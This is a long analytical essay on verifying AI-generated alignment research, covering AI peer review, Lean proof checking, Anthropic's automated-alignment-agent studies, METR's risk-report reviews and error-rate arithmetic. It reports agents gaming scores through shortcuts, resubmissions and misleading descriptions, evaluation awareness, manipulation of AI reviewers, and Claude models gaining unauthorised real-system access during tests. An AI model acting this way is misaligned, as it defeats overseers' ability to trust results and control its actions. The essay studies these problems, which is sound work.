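Conferences have started using AI reviewers without waiting for this evidence. The AI conference AAAI gave each of the 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting an AI-written review. It did this openly, describing the reviews as "an additional perspective" alongside those of human experts. Because the AI reviews are added to the human ones, just as many people look for an error the AI misses, unless they check less carefully because a machine has already checked the paper.

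Undeclared use is harder to assess. Pangram Labs, which makes software that detects AI-written text, estimated in November 2025 that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated. Such estimates depend on the software's accuracy, and they do not measure how carefully reviewers read the papers.

Replacing human reviews with AI reviews can make a paper's reviews less independent, even if each AI review is just as good. ICLR 2026 had 19,814 submissions and needed about 80,000 reviews, according to Alharbi, so each paper received about four. If AI had written 21% of these, spread randomly across papers, about 20% of papers would have received at least two AI reviews. For those papers, the area chair would see four apparently separate opinions, although two of them could come from the same model and miss the same errors.

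Reviewers who rely on AI most may get the least out of it, because someone in a hurry is likely to write a short request and use whichever model is at hand. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* reported detection rates from 11% to 64% with a one-sentence request, and a reader could not tell from the finished review which rate to expect. A conference that runs its own system can at least choose the model, write detailed instructions and test the result with planted errors.

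One weakness of a central system is that authors can learn what it misses. Teo and colleagues found that authors can still manipulate AI review systems with text written for that purpose. Training agents on an AI reviewer's verdicts would also favour faults that the reviewer misses, just as training on human approval favours faults that people miss.

### What a proof checker guarantees

One way to avoid this problem is to use checks that do not depend on anyone's judgement. Skepthical includes some checks of this kind, which run calculations and algebra in ordinary software. In an analysis of its astrophysics reviews, the part that recalculates numbers identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that the system found, but the part that checks equations identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical ones. A language model reading the whole paper found most of the others. The numerical check missed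 errors mainly because the system had not selected the relevant statement for checking.

A proof checker removes this gap by making the author state everything. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

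A proof that no human could follow in a lifetime is therefore as trustworthy as a short one. People still have to trust the kernel, but it is small enough for experts to examine closely, and many thousands of proofs rely on it. They also need to check that the author has not added an unproved assumption as an axiom, which is easy because Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Some mismatches come from technical conventions. In Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 if both are declared as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). These conventions are consistent and convenient, but a theorem that involves division or subtraction may mean something slightly different from the same formula in a textbook.

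Other mismatches come from the definitions. Suppose someone proves that every network with a certain property is stable, but has defined the property so strictly that no network has it. The proof is valid, but the theorem doesn't apply to any actual network. To notice this, a reader would have to study the definition or try to construct a network that has the property.

This still leaves much less for a person to check. The statement of a theorem may take ten lines and its proof ten thousand, and the reader has to understand only the ten lines and the definitions they use. This may be quick if other mathematicians have already used those definitions many times. New definitions, which a new field like alignment research would need, deserve most of the reader's attention.

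A developer who rewards agents for proofs that the checker accepts also has to control who writes the formal statement to be proved. An agent cannot get the checker to accept a false theorem, but an agent that chooses how to formalise the question can earn the reward by proving something easier. The simplest precaution is for people to write the formal statement first and keep the agent from changing it.

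### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

The largest trial of this way of working began on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The Xena Project, which promotes formal proof among mathematicians, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

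That is about 325 manuscripts. Mathematicians can leave the proofs in these to the checker and focus on whether each formal statement matches the claim in the text. Somebody still has to read the arguments in the other 400 or so.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). The kernel would normally reject a formal proof with a wrong sign, but in an ordinary manuscript the error can go unnoticed until someone repeats the calculation. The three withdrawn manuscripts are only 0.4% of the 722, but the share with errors could be higher, because OpenAI withdrew these within a day and checking the other informal proofs will take far longer.

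The number of attempts shows why a proof checker is valuable. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That means it made no publishable progress on about 3,600 of them. Suppose each of those attempts had produced a plausible but wrong proof, and reviewers caught 95% of the wrong proofs and accepted every correct one. About 180 wrong results would have passed alongside the 372 good ones, so about a third of the accepted results would be false. Reviewers that accurate would be far better than any human or AI reviewer in the planted-error tests. A proof checker would have rejected all the wrong proofs.

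People could treat some claims in safety research this way. For example, an agent could prove that a monitoring program blocks every command on a list of dangerous ones, and a person could confirm in a few minutes that the formal statement matches that claim. The proof would not cover dangerous commands missing from the list.

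## Whether alignment results can be tested instead of judged

A proof checker can verify only formally stated claims, and few claims in alignment research are that precise. Many do come with a score, though, such as the share of test questions on which a model lied. If such scores could show that a system is safe, the errors reviewers miss would matter much less. In two Anthropic studies from 2026, AI agents worked on alignment problems and a program scored the results. These studies give some idea of how much such scores can show.

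### From a score to a forecast

Suppose a developer reports that a new training method cut the share of questions on which a model lied from 40% to 10%. Anyone who has both versions of the model, the questions and the scoring program can recompute the two numbers. The developer may also make the broader claim that the method made the model more honest, but the model may only have learned to recognise this kind of question. An even broader claim is that the method will keep the next, more capable model honest when it does real work unobserved, which nobody can test yet because that model doesn't exist.

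Other results in alignment research fall at various points along this range.

| Claim | What could check it | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A model gets 90% on an honesty test | Running the test again | Very little |
| A training method makes this model more honest | Other honesty tests, including some that the method's inventor never saw | Whether the tests cover the situations that matter |
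| A tool finds hidden misbehaviour | Trying it on models that researchers have trained to misbehave | Whether other misaligned models would resemble those |
| A released model rarely does serious harm | Records of what it does in use | Whether the records are complete and somebody would notice the harm |
| The next model will not be scheming | No direct test before its release | How much all the indirect evidence is worth |

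According to Bowkis and colleagues, research on making models more capable mostly deals with things that are easy to measure. Researchers train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can do the same with their own benchmarks, but they then have to decide what the scores imply for the claims further down the table.

### One problem with a single score

In Anthropic's first study, from April 2026, nine copies of Claude outperformed two human researchers on the problem of how to supervise an AI system more capable than its supervisor. Researchers can imitate this situation with two models. The weaker model teaches the stronger one using answers it rates as good, some of which are wrong. Ideally, the student works out what those answers were meant to show and outperforms the teacher.

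The score, called *performance gap recovered*, measures how far the student gets:

performance gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) / (student's best possible result − teacher's result)

The best possible result is what the student achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% on a test and the student's best possible result is 80%, a student that gets 70% has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5. A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0.

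The two researchers spent seven days refining four methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents could share findings on a forum and send each idea to a server for scoring. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents had recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, the researchers' student would get about 65% and the agents' student just over 79%.

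The agents had developed their methods on a set of chat tasks, so Anthropic tried the best two on mathematics and coding. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in coding. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that this trial covered only one idea and used a simple scoring method. But it found that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, so their methods may fail elsewhere.

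The 0.97 was correct, and other researchers can recompute it from the published code and data. A reviewer could have checked every line without finding a mistake. It would still have been wrong to assume that the method would also work on a commercial model, and it took another experiment to show that this assumption was doubtful.

Some agents also raised the score without making progress on supervision. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but they would have looked like successes from the score alone.

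### Ten failures and several tests

In the follow-up Anthropic published in August, Chen and colleagues made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, and obeying instructions hidden in a document by an outsider. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method was limited to about half an hour of training on one chip.

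Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares (the *n*th root of their product, for *n* benchmarks). This rewards methods that improve every benchmark. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If a method left even one benchmark unimproved, its overall score was zero. A separate check disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

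The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Chen and colleagues then tested whether the improvements were real in three other ways:

- On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though none of these had more than 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training).
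- In audits with Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial situations to provoke bad behaviour, the methods helped for almost every failure and length of conversation.

When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the results did not carry over to the unseen one, so using several measures seems to have mattered.

The unseen benchmark also guards against luck. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and if 150 equally good methods each receive a slightly random score, the highest scorer will on average appear about 2.6 standard deviations better than it is. Luck on one test does not usually repeat on another. Chen and colleagues also urge caution about their comparison with 28 human researchers, whose ideas did worse than the agents' best methods on all seven failures the researchers worked on, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after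 seeing the results.

A monitor also read the records of all 1,601 methods, and Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of them (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In the others, the agent had broken the rules about training data or given reviewers a misleading description. None of the 39 is among the study's reported winners. The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor ran on the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on high scores might manipulate the evaluation itself.

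One early trial came closer to having each generation of AI help align the next. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, the agent closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. This is weaker evidence than the results on unseen benchmarks, because the agent was trying to improve its score on that same audit. The audit also covered only the ten chosen failures, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

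### What the scores stand for

Chen and colleagues used benchmarks to avoid relying on fallible human judgement. But a language model grades the free-form answers in some of them, so the scores can still depend on fallible judgement. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that all of these tests are indirect measures of how a model will behave in use.

The unseen test for reward hacking, for instance, uses MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games. A model that plays these games without exploiting the scoring may still cheat on a programming task. Somebody has to judge how much one behaviour reveals about the other, and that judgement may also be hard to supervise. A more elaborate training scheme does not avoid the problem. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones.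 If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn only to predict the results of bad tests.

A failure that nobody has thought of has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues list such unforeseen failures among the main ways their approach could go wrong, along with failures that appear only when an agent works for days. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour to train and test, but far fewer when each requires many long runs. Alignment research might then fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

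Additional tests can still make a score a more reliable measure of the property it stands for. Suppose that agents propose 100 methods, of which 20 make a model more honest and 80 only change how it answers typical test questions. All 20 real improvements pass an honesty test, and so do a quarter of the superficial ones, so half of the 40 methods that pass are real improvements. If those 40 methods then take a second, independent test that is equally good, 25 pass, and 80% of these are real improvements. After a third such test, about 94% of the methods that pass are real improvements.

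This depends on the tests being independent. If the superficial methods pass the first test because the model detects that it is being tested, they may pass the second and third for the same reason, in which case the share of real improvements would stay at half. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. In the trial on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased it, but that precaution is only as good as their measure of it.

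Researchers can also train a model to have a particular fault, then see whether a test or monitoring tool finds it. Like the planted-error experiments on reviewers, these trials can show that a test is clearly too weak if it finds none of the faults. They are a useful check, but even a test that finds every planted fault may still miss one that arises in some other way.

### When later events expose mistakes

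Weak peer review is tolerable in most sciences because later work also tests the results. Researchers who build on a wrong result find that their own experiments don't work, and they eventually abandon the result. Until then, the mistake usually wastes only time and money.

Bowkis and colleagues object that researchers may discover an error about a very capable system only after a catastrophe. They also expect the problem to grow as agents become more capable, because such agents can design more complicated experiments, which are harder to evaluate, and can be misaligned in more ways that researchers need to test for.

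A good record would not provide much reassurance about small risks either. If ten successive systems each had a 26% chance of being a schemer, all ten would still turn out to be safe about 5% of the time, so by the usual statistical standard, ten safe systems don't rule out a risk that high. Ruling out a risk of 1% would take about 300 safe systems. A developer therefore can't confirm from experience alone that its low risk estimates are calibrated.

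The argument is much weaker for today's systems. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Developers can also learn from failures after they happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the cases it had found by then to poor operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.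 The company then changed its practices.

This feedback was useful but slow. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. The fourth happened in January 2026 but came to light only in August, while Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by August Anthropic had released that model's successor, Opus 4.7. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Anthropic had described both alignment problems in earlier reports on its models, but knowing about them was not enough to prevent the incidents.

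If each generation of AI helps to assess the next, a developer that takes seven months to discover a problem in a model may do so only after that model has helped approve its successor. Feedback can therefore fail well before AI systems can hide their objectives from everyone. Developers could shorten this delay by searching transcripts more thoroughly and releasing models less often.

Developers could also test their own judgement. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast new kinds of failure in one generation of AI systems from what is known about the previous one, using past generations as examples. Without a special model, a developer could do something similar by writing down before each release which kinds of misbehaviour it expects and how often, then comparing the forecast with what happens. Over several releases, it would learn whether its assessments tend to be too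 optimistic about ordinary failures, but not whether they are right about a catastrophic one, since no past system provides an example.

### METR's review of a real safety assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of an overall safety assessment. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, an analysis of the current models' training, and alignment tests on them. The section also includes a review by Claude. Overall, Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very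 low" in its previous report, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

METR's review of the section appeared in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they did not test the models or examine the underlying data themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

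Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

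The verdict alone shows that outside experts agreed with Anthropic, but not that they relied on the models' limited capability, a reason that weakens as models improve. Limited capability is easier to test than good intentions because researchers can give a model a dangerous task in a safe setting and see whether it succeeds, although the model might deliberately do badly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. An assessment that relies on limited capability may therefore need replacing soon.

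Evaluation awareness would also weaken several of Anthropic's arguments. If models often recognise tests, good results on the current tests are weaker evidence, and so is the good record of earlier models, to the extent that it came from similar tests. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models get larger. METR (2026) had already raised the issue in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment tests were, partly because the model might have recognised them.

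Better access can help outside experts form a more independent view. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D.

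Other researchers can check little of this work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in assessing research acceleration, saying it could help competitors. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators. Cotra also thinks that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that the field has no settled way to measure that risk. Publication would let more people look for errors, but it would not remove the need for judgement. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about what it showed.

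## Whether these detection rates are high enough for acceptance at scale

METR's reviewers assessed a single report. A developer whose agents write hundreds of papers would have to decide which to rely on, and would want to know how many of the accepted papers are wrong. That number depends as much on how many papers were flawed before review as on how often review stops a flawed paper.

### From the detection rate to the residual error rate

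Let f be the share of submitted papers that contain a serious error, d the chance that review stops a flawed paper, and r the chance that it stops a sound one. Of all submissions, a share f(1 − d) is flawed and gets through, and a share (1 − f)(1 − r) is sound and gets through. The residual error rate is the flawed part of everything that gets through:

residual error rate = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − r)]

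Suppose half of the submissions are flawed (f = 0.5) and review never stops a sound paper (r = 0). If a reviewer stops 29% of flawed papers, the average detection rate in the first round of the *BMJ* training trial, then 35.5 flawed papers and 50 sound ones are accepted out of every 100 submissions, so 42% of accepted papers are flawed. Three such reviewers would stop 64% of flawed papers if their misses were independent, and 26% of accepted papers would be flawed. If review stopped 90% of flawed papers, a higher rate than any human or AI reviewer achieved overall in the planted-error tests, 9% of accepted papers would still be flawed.

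The result changes a great deal with f. The table keeps r at 0.

| Flawed share of submissions | Review stops 29% | Review stops 64% | Review stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 42% | 26% | 9% |
| 80% | 74% | 59% | 29% |

When 20% of papers are flawed, one reviewer leaves a smaller share of flawed papers among those accepted than three reviewers do when half are flawed. A developer may therefore gain more from building agents that make fewer mistakes than from improving review.

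Nobody knows f, the share of submissions that are flawed, for AI-produced alignment research. For human machine-learning papers, the audit by Bianchi and colleagues suggested that about a fifth of published papers contain a real substantive error. If review stopped between 29% and 64% of flawed submissions, and rejections for other reasons, such as dullness, affected sound and flawed papers at the same rate, then 26% to 41% of submissions would have been flawed. This rough estimate suggests that 50% is a pessimistic but not absurd starting point.

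Rejecting sound papers raises the share of accepted papers that are flawed. If review rejects 20% of sound papers rather than none, that share rises from 42% to 47% with one reviewer, and from 9% to 11% with the 90% process. If review rejects sound and flawed papers at the same rate, the flawed share is the same as before review, however many papers it rejects.

### Finding an error is not the same as stopping a paper

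The planted-error experiments measured how often a reviewer reports a given error, whereas d is how often review stops a flawed paper. If a paper has as many errors as those in the *BMJ* trial, d can be well above the detection rate. It can be below that rate for a paper with a single error, because the editor may not act on the report. If three reviewers report 64% of errors and the editor acts on three quarters of those reports, d falls from 64% to 48%. With half of submissions flawed, this raises the residual error rate from 26% to 34%.

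A lone reviewer's objection can disappear during discussion. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* reports that in 2025, reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5% after author replies and discussion. Ratings far below a paper's other scores were especially likely to rise. About three in ten of the papers that weren't withdrawn had one score well below the rest, and the reviewer raised it in half of those cases. The conference accepted 53% of the papers where the low score was raised, compared with 19% where it stayed. Some of these reviewers had no doubt misunderstood the paper and changed their minds for good reasons, while others may have found a real error and given way. The scores don't show how many reviewers were in each group. An AI agent that can answer every objection at length, and whose training rewarded it for convincing people, would probably win more of these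 arguments than it should.

Authors can also fix the errors that reviewers find. In the example above, if authors fixed every error that a single reviewer caught and the editor then accepted the papers, 35.5% of the accepted papers would be flawed instead of 42%. This is an advantage of review over simple rejection if somebody checks the fixes, because an agent can easily satisfy a reviewer by rewording the claim without changing the experiment.

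### When an assessment needs every paper to be sound

Suppose a safety assessment rests on ten papers and fails if any one of them is wrong. One paper might show that the monitoring system works, another that the model cannot disable it, and another that nobody can steal the model. If flaws occur independently, the chance that all ten are sound is the chance that one accepted paper is sound, raised to the tenth power.

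| Chance that review stops a flawed paper | Flawed share of accepted papers | Chance that all ten are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 42% | 0.5% |
| 64% | 26% | 5% |
| 90% | 9% | 39% |
| 99% | 1% | 91% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 95% |

These figures again assume that half of the submissions are flawed and that review stops no sound ones. To be 95% confident in all ten, the developer would need review that stops about 99.5% of flawed papers. If 20% of submissions were flawed, it would need to stop about 98%, and if 5% were flawed, about 90%. No tested form of reading comes close to 98%.

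When a conclusion depends on all ten accepted papers being right, correlated errors do less harm than independent ones. At a 9% residual error rate, independent errors leave a 39% chance that all ten are sound, because each paper adds its own chance of failure. If the flaws all came from one cause, so that either all ten papers were wrong or none were, that chance would be 91%.

### When papers support the same claim

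Undetected flaws matter much less if the ten papers are separate lines of evidence for one claim and any one sound paper would be enough to support it. The claim then loses its support only if all ten are flawed. Even with one reviewer per paper and 42% of accepted papers flawed, this would happen about once in 6,600 cases if the flaws were independent.

Suppose all ten papers also rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. For example, they might all assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it detects a test. If the assumption is false, every paper fails, even if the rest of the work is sound. The overall chance that the claim has no sound support is therefore 10% plus 90% of the chance that all ten papers are flawed for separate reasons.

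| Number of papers | No sound support if flaws are independent | No sound support with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 47% |
| 3 | 7% | 16% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 10% |

After about five papers, further ones add almost no assurance. A developer who treated the ten papers as independent would underestimate the risk more than 600-fold. Testing the assumption directly would reduce the risk far more than another hundred papers would. If a test detected a false assumption 90% of the time and never rejected a true one, passing it would reduce the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to about 1%.

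A false claim can also accumulate supporting papers. If flawed experiments favour the claim one time in three, an agent that runs thirty and writes up only the favourable results will produce about ten supporting papers. Someone who sees only those ten may think the evidence is overwhelming. Human researchers do this too, but agents can run thirty experiments in a day, so a developer has to count the attempts that didn't support the claim.

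Bowkis and colleagues worry most about shared assumptions that nobody has noticed. They point out that comparing papers two at a time is not enough, because a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear to. The dependence can also change suddenly. For instance, many results may rest on the unstated assumption that a model cannot interfere with its own training, and all of them would fail together when a model learned to do so.

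One proposal is to borrow the Bayesian belief network from safety-critical engineering. This is a diagram of which conclusions depend on which assumptions, with a probability attached to each link. To draw one, a developer has to state, for example, that ten papers share a premise, and a computer can then calculate the effect. The network cannot include a premise that nobody has thought of. The developer could also ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to understand, but would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

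### Ten times the output and the same reviewers

All the detection rates so far depend on reviewers having a few hours per paper. If agents multiply a group's output by ten and the number of reviewers stays the same, the three people who review a paper will have a combined 54 minutes for it, down from nine hours.

No experiment seems to have measured how a reviewer's detection rate changes with reading time. On a pessimistic assumption, each minute of reading is equally likely to turn up a given error. Three reviewers who catch 64% of errors in nine hours would then catch only about 10% in 54 minutes. If half of the submissions were flawed, review would lower the share of flawed papers only from 50% of submissions to 47% of accepted papers.

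Radiology offers a more hopeful comparison. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of scans for growths in the bowel, found that radiologists who spent longer on the scans they judged clear detected slightly more growths, with a detection rate about 1% higher for each 16% of extra time. If this relationship held far beyond the data, a tenfold cut in time would reduce detections by around 15%, so the three reviewers would still catch about half of the errors and leave roughly a third of the accepted papers flawed. But a radiologist searches for one familiar thing in a familiar kind of image, and the study compared people who worked at different speeds, not the same people with and without a deadline. A reviewer with 18 minutes could check the abstract against the tables but could hardly follow a proof, so the loss would probably be much larger for papers than for scans.

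The developer does not have to spread its reviewers so thinly. It could give a tenth of the papers their full nine hours and accept only from those. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a simple formula for how much output can be checked when some of the checking is mechanical:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × (reviewer time available / reviewer time needed)

Here m is the share that machines can check without people, and the result cannot exceed 1. If m is 0.2 and reviewers could just keep up before, a tenfold increase in output reduces the share checked to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. If m is 0.9, the share falls only to 91%. The formula describes capacity, not accuracy, so a mechanical check that misses errors counts the same as a perfect one.

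Human research is already growing faster than the supply of reviewers. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for conferences on language processing, rose 62% between its January and May 2026 cycles, from 10,518 to 17,087. The number of reviewers rose by 23%, and qualified area chairs increased from 1,415 to 1,424. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites data from a large submission system in which journals' invitations to review more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, while the share that researchers accepted fell from 43% to 22%. Editors therefore had to send more than twice as many invitations to get about the same number of reviews.

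It is less clear whether this has made reviews worse. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, found no consistent decline in the typical review at ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review. They measured how much a review contains, whether authors can act on its suggestions and whether it refers to specific parts of the paper, but not whether it finds the errors. Gan reports that ICLR kept about four reviews per paper from 2021, though the reviews became shorter after 2022 and reviewers became less confident. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* reports that the number fell in 2027, to 3.09 reviews per paper by early November from 3.9 the year before, after submissions more than doubled. In its simulation, restoring the missing reviews would take about fifty working years of reviewers' time and raise the share of accepted papers that belong among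 the best from 58.5% to only 60.8%.

Conferences have coped this well mainly because human authors can also review. AI agents that write papers do not add human reviewers, and conferences already receive some papers from groups that supply no reviewers. ICLR reported in its submission policies for 2027 that about 20% of the papers submitted the year before had no author on the reviewing committee, and it expected a much higher share in 2027. Among papers that went to full review, it accepted those with no author on the committee about half as often as the others.

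At the journal *Organization Science*, editors have so far kept up by rejecting papers quickly. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report that submissions rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and that papers with heavily AI-generated text account for nearly all of the increase. The editors rejected almost all of these papers, many before sending them to reviewers. But Gartenberg and colleagues, who are editors there, call the current system unsustainable and write that "the humans are getting tired". Quick rejection also works best when a bad paper's flaws are easy to see.

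Achim's economic model suggests why peer review may become harder. An ambitious paper used to take so much work that weak researchers seldom attempted one, so editors could treat ambition as a sign of quality. When AI makes ambitious papers easy to produce, editors lose that signal and spend more of their reviewers' time on weak work. Reviewers then find the job less worthwhile and do less of it. Past a certain point in the model, making research easier to produce stops increasing the amount of verified knowledge and can reduce it, even if editors respond as well as they can. This result is theoretical and assumes that reviewers volunteer because they expect to help science. A company can pay its reviewers, but it cannot use effort as a sign of quality either, because its AI agents polish everything equally.

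Companies may also run short of qualified reviewers later. Gan argues that researchers learn to judge work by doing it, making mistakes and seeing what a correct result requires. If agents take over junior tasks, fewer people will develop that skill, and the shortage will appear only when today's beginners should have become senior reviewers. Gan has not yet tested this prediction.

### Reviewers who lean on AI

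A developer could expand its reviewing capacity with AI reviewers, which cost a few dollars per paper. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good, written by well-paid experts. They found the AI reviews better by every measure they could construct. If this advantage extends to catching serious errors in alignment papers, checking could grow as fast as research output. The person who signs off on the result would still have to decide when to disagree with the AI reviewer.

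In medicine, people are not very good at catching an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

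If reviewers reacted in the same way, human sign-off would add little. Suppose an AI reviewer stops 70% of flawed papers and a person working independently would catch 29% of the rest, for a total of 79%. If the AI reviewer's approval reduced the person's detection rate by the same proportion as the wrong suggestions reduced the radiologists' accuracy, an experienced person would add about five percentage points instead of nine, and an inexperienced one about two. These figures may be too high, because the errors that the AI reviewer misses are probably harder to catch than average.

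People can still do better with AI than without it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI feedback was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, the feedback helps overall if it is right more than about a quarter of the time. But a growing share of the remaining mistakes will be the AI's own, and those should most concern a developer worried about errors that AI authors and AI reviewers share.

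Training may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on AI. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors still reasoned significantly worse about the cases than those who received correct advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians saw advice that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, averaged across three models from different families. That group scored significantly higher. A developer could show its reviewers similar ratings, although a green rating would mislead them whenever all the models missed the same error.

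A more basic precaution is to have people write down what they think is wrong with a paper before they see the AI review. Forbidding AI help is hard to enforce. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some ICML 2026 reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions, but 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model. A developer that counts on a purely human second opinion may therefore get one written with AI help.

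### What different acceptance rules guarantee

Suppose the agents have written 1,000 papers. The rules below differ both in cost and in what the developer learns.

| Rule | Cost | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Three people read every paper | 9,000 hours | An accepted set of which 26% is flawed, if half of the papers were flawed and review stops 64% of those |
| Three people read 100 papers at random | 900 hours | An estimate of how many of the 1,000 are flawed, and no improvement in the 900 unread ones |
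| Reviewers read 100 papers with planted errors | 900 hours, plus the planting | The reviewers' detection rate to within about 10 percentage points, for errors like the planted ones |
| Other researchers repeat 60 papers at random | 60 new studies | If none fails, 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the papers would fail |
| Other researchers repeat 300 papers at random | 300 new studies | If none fails, 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% would fail |

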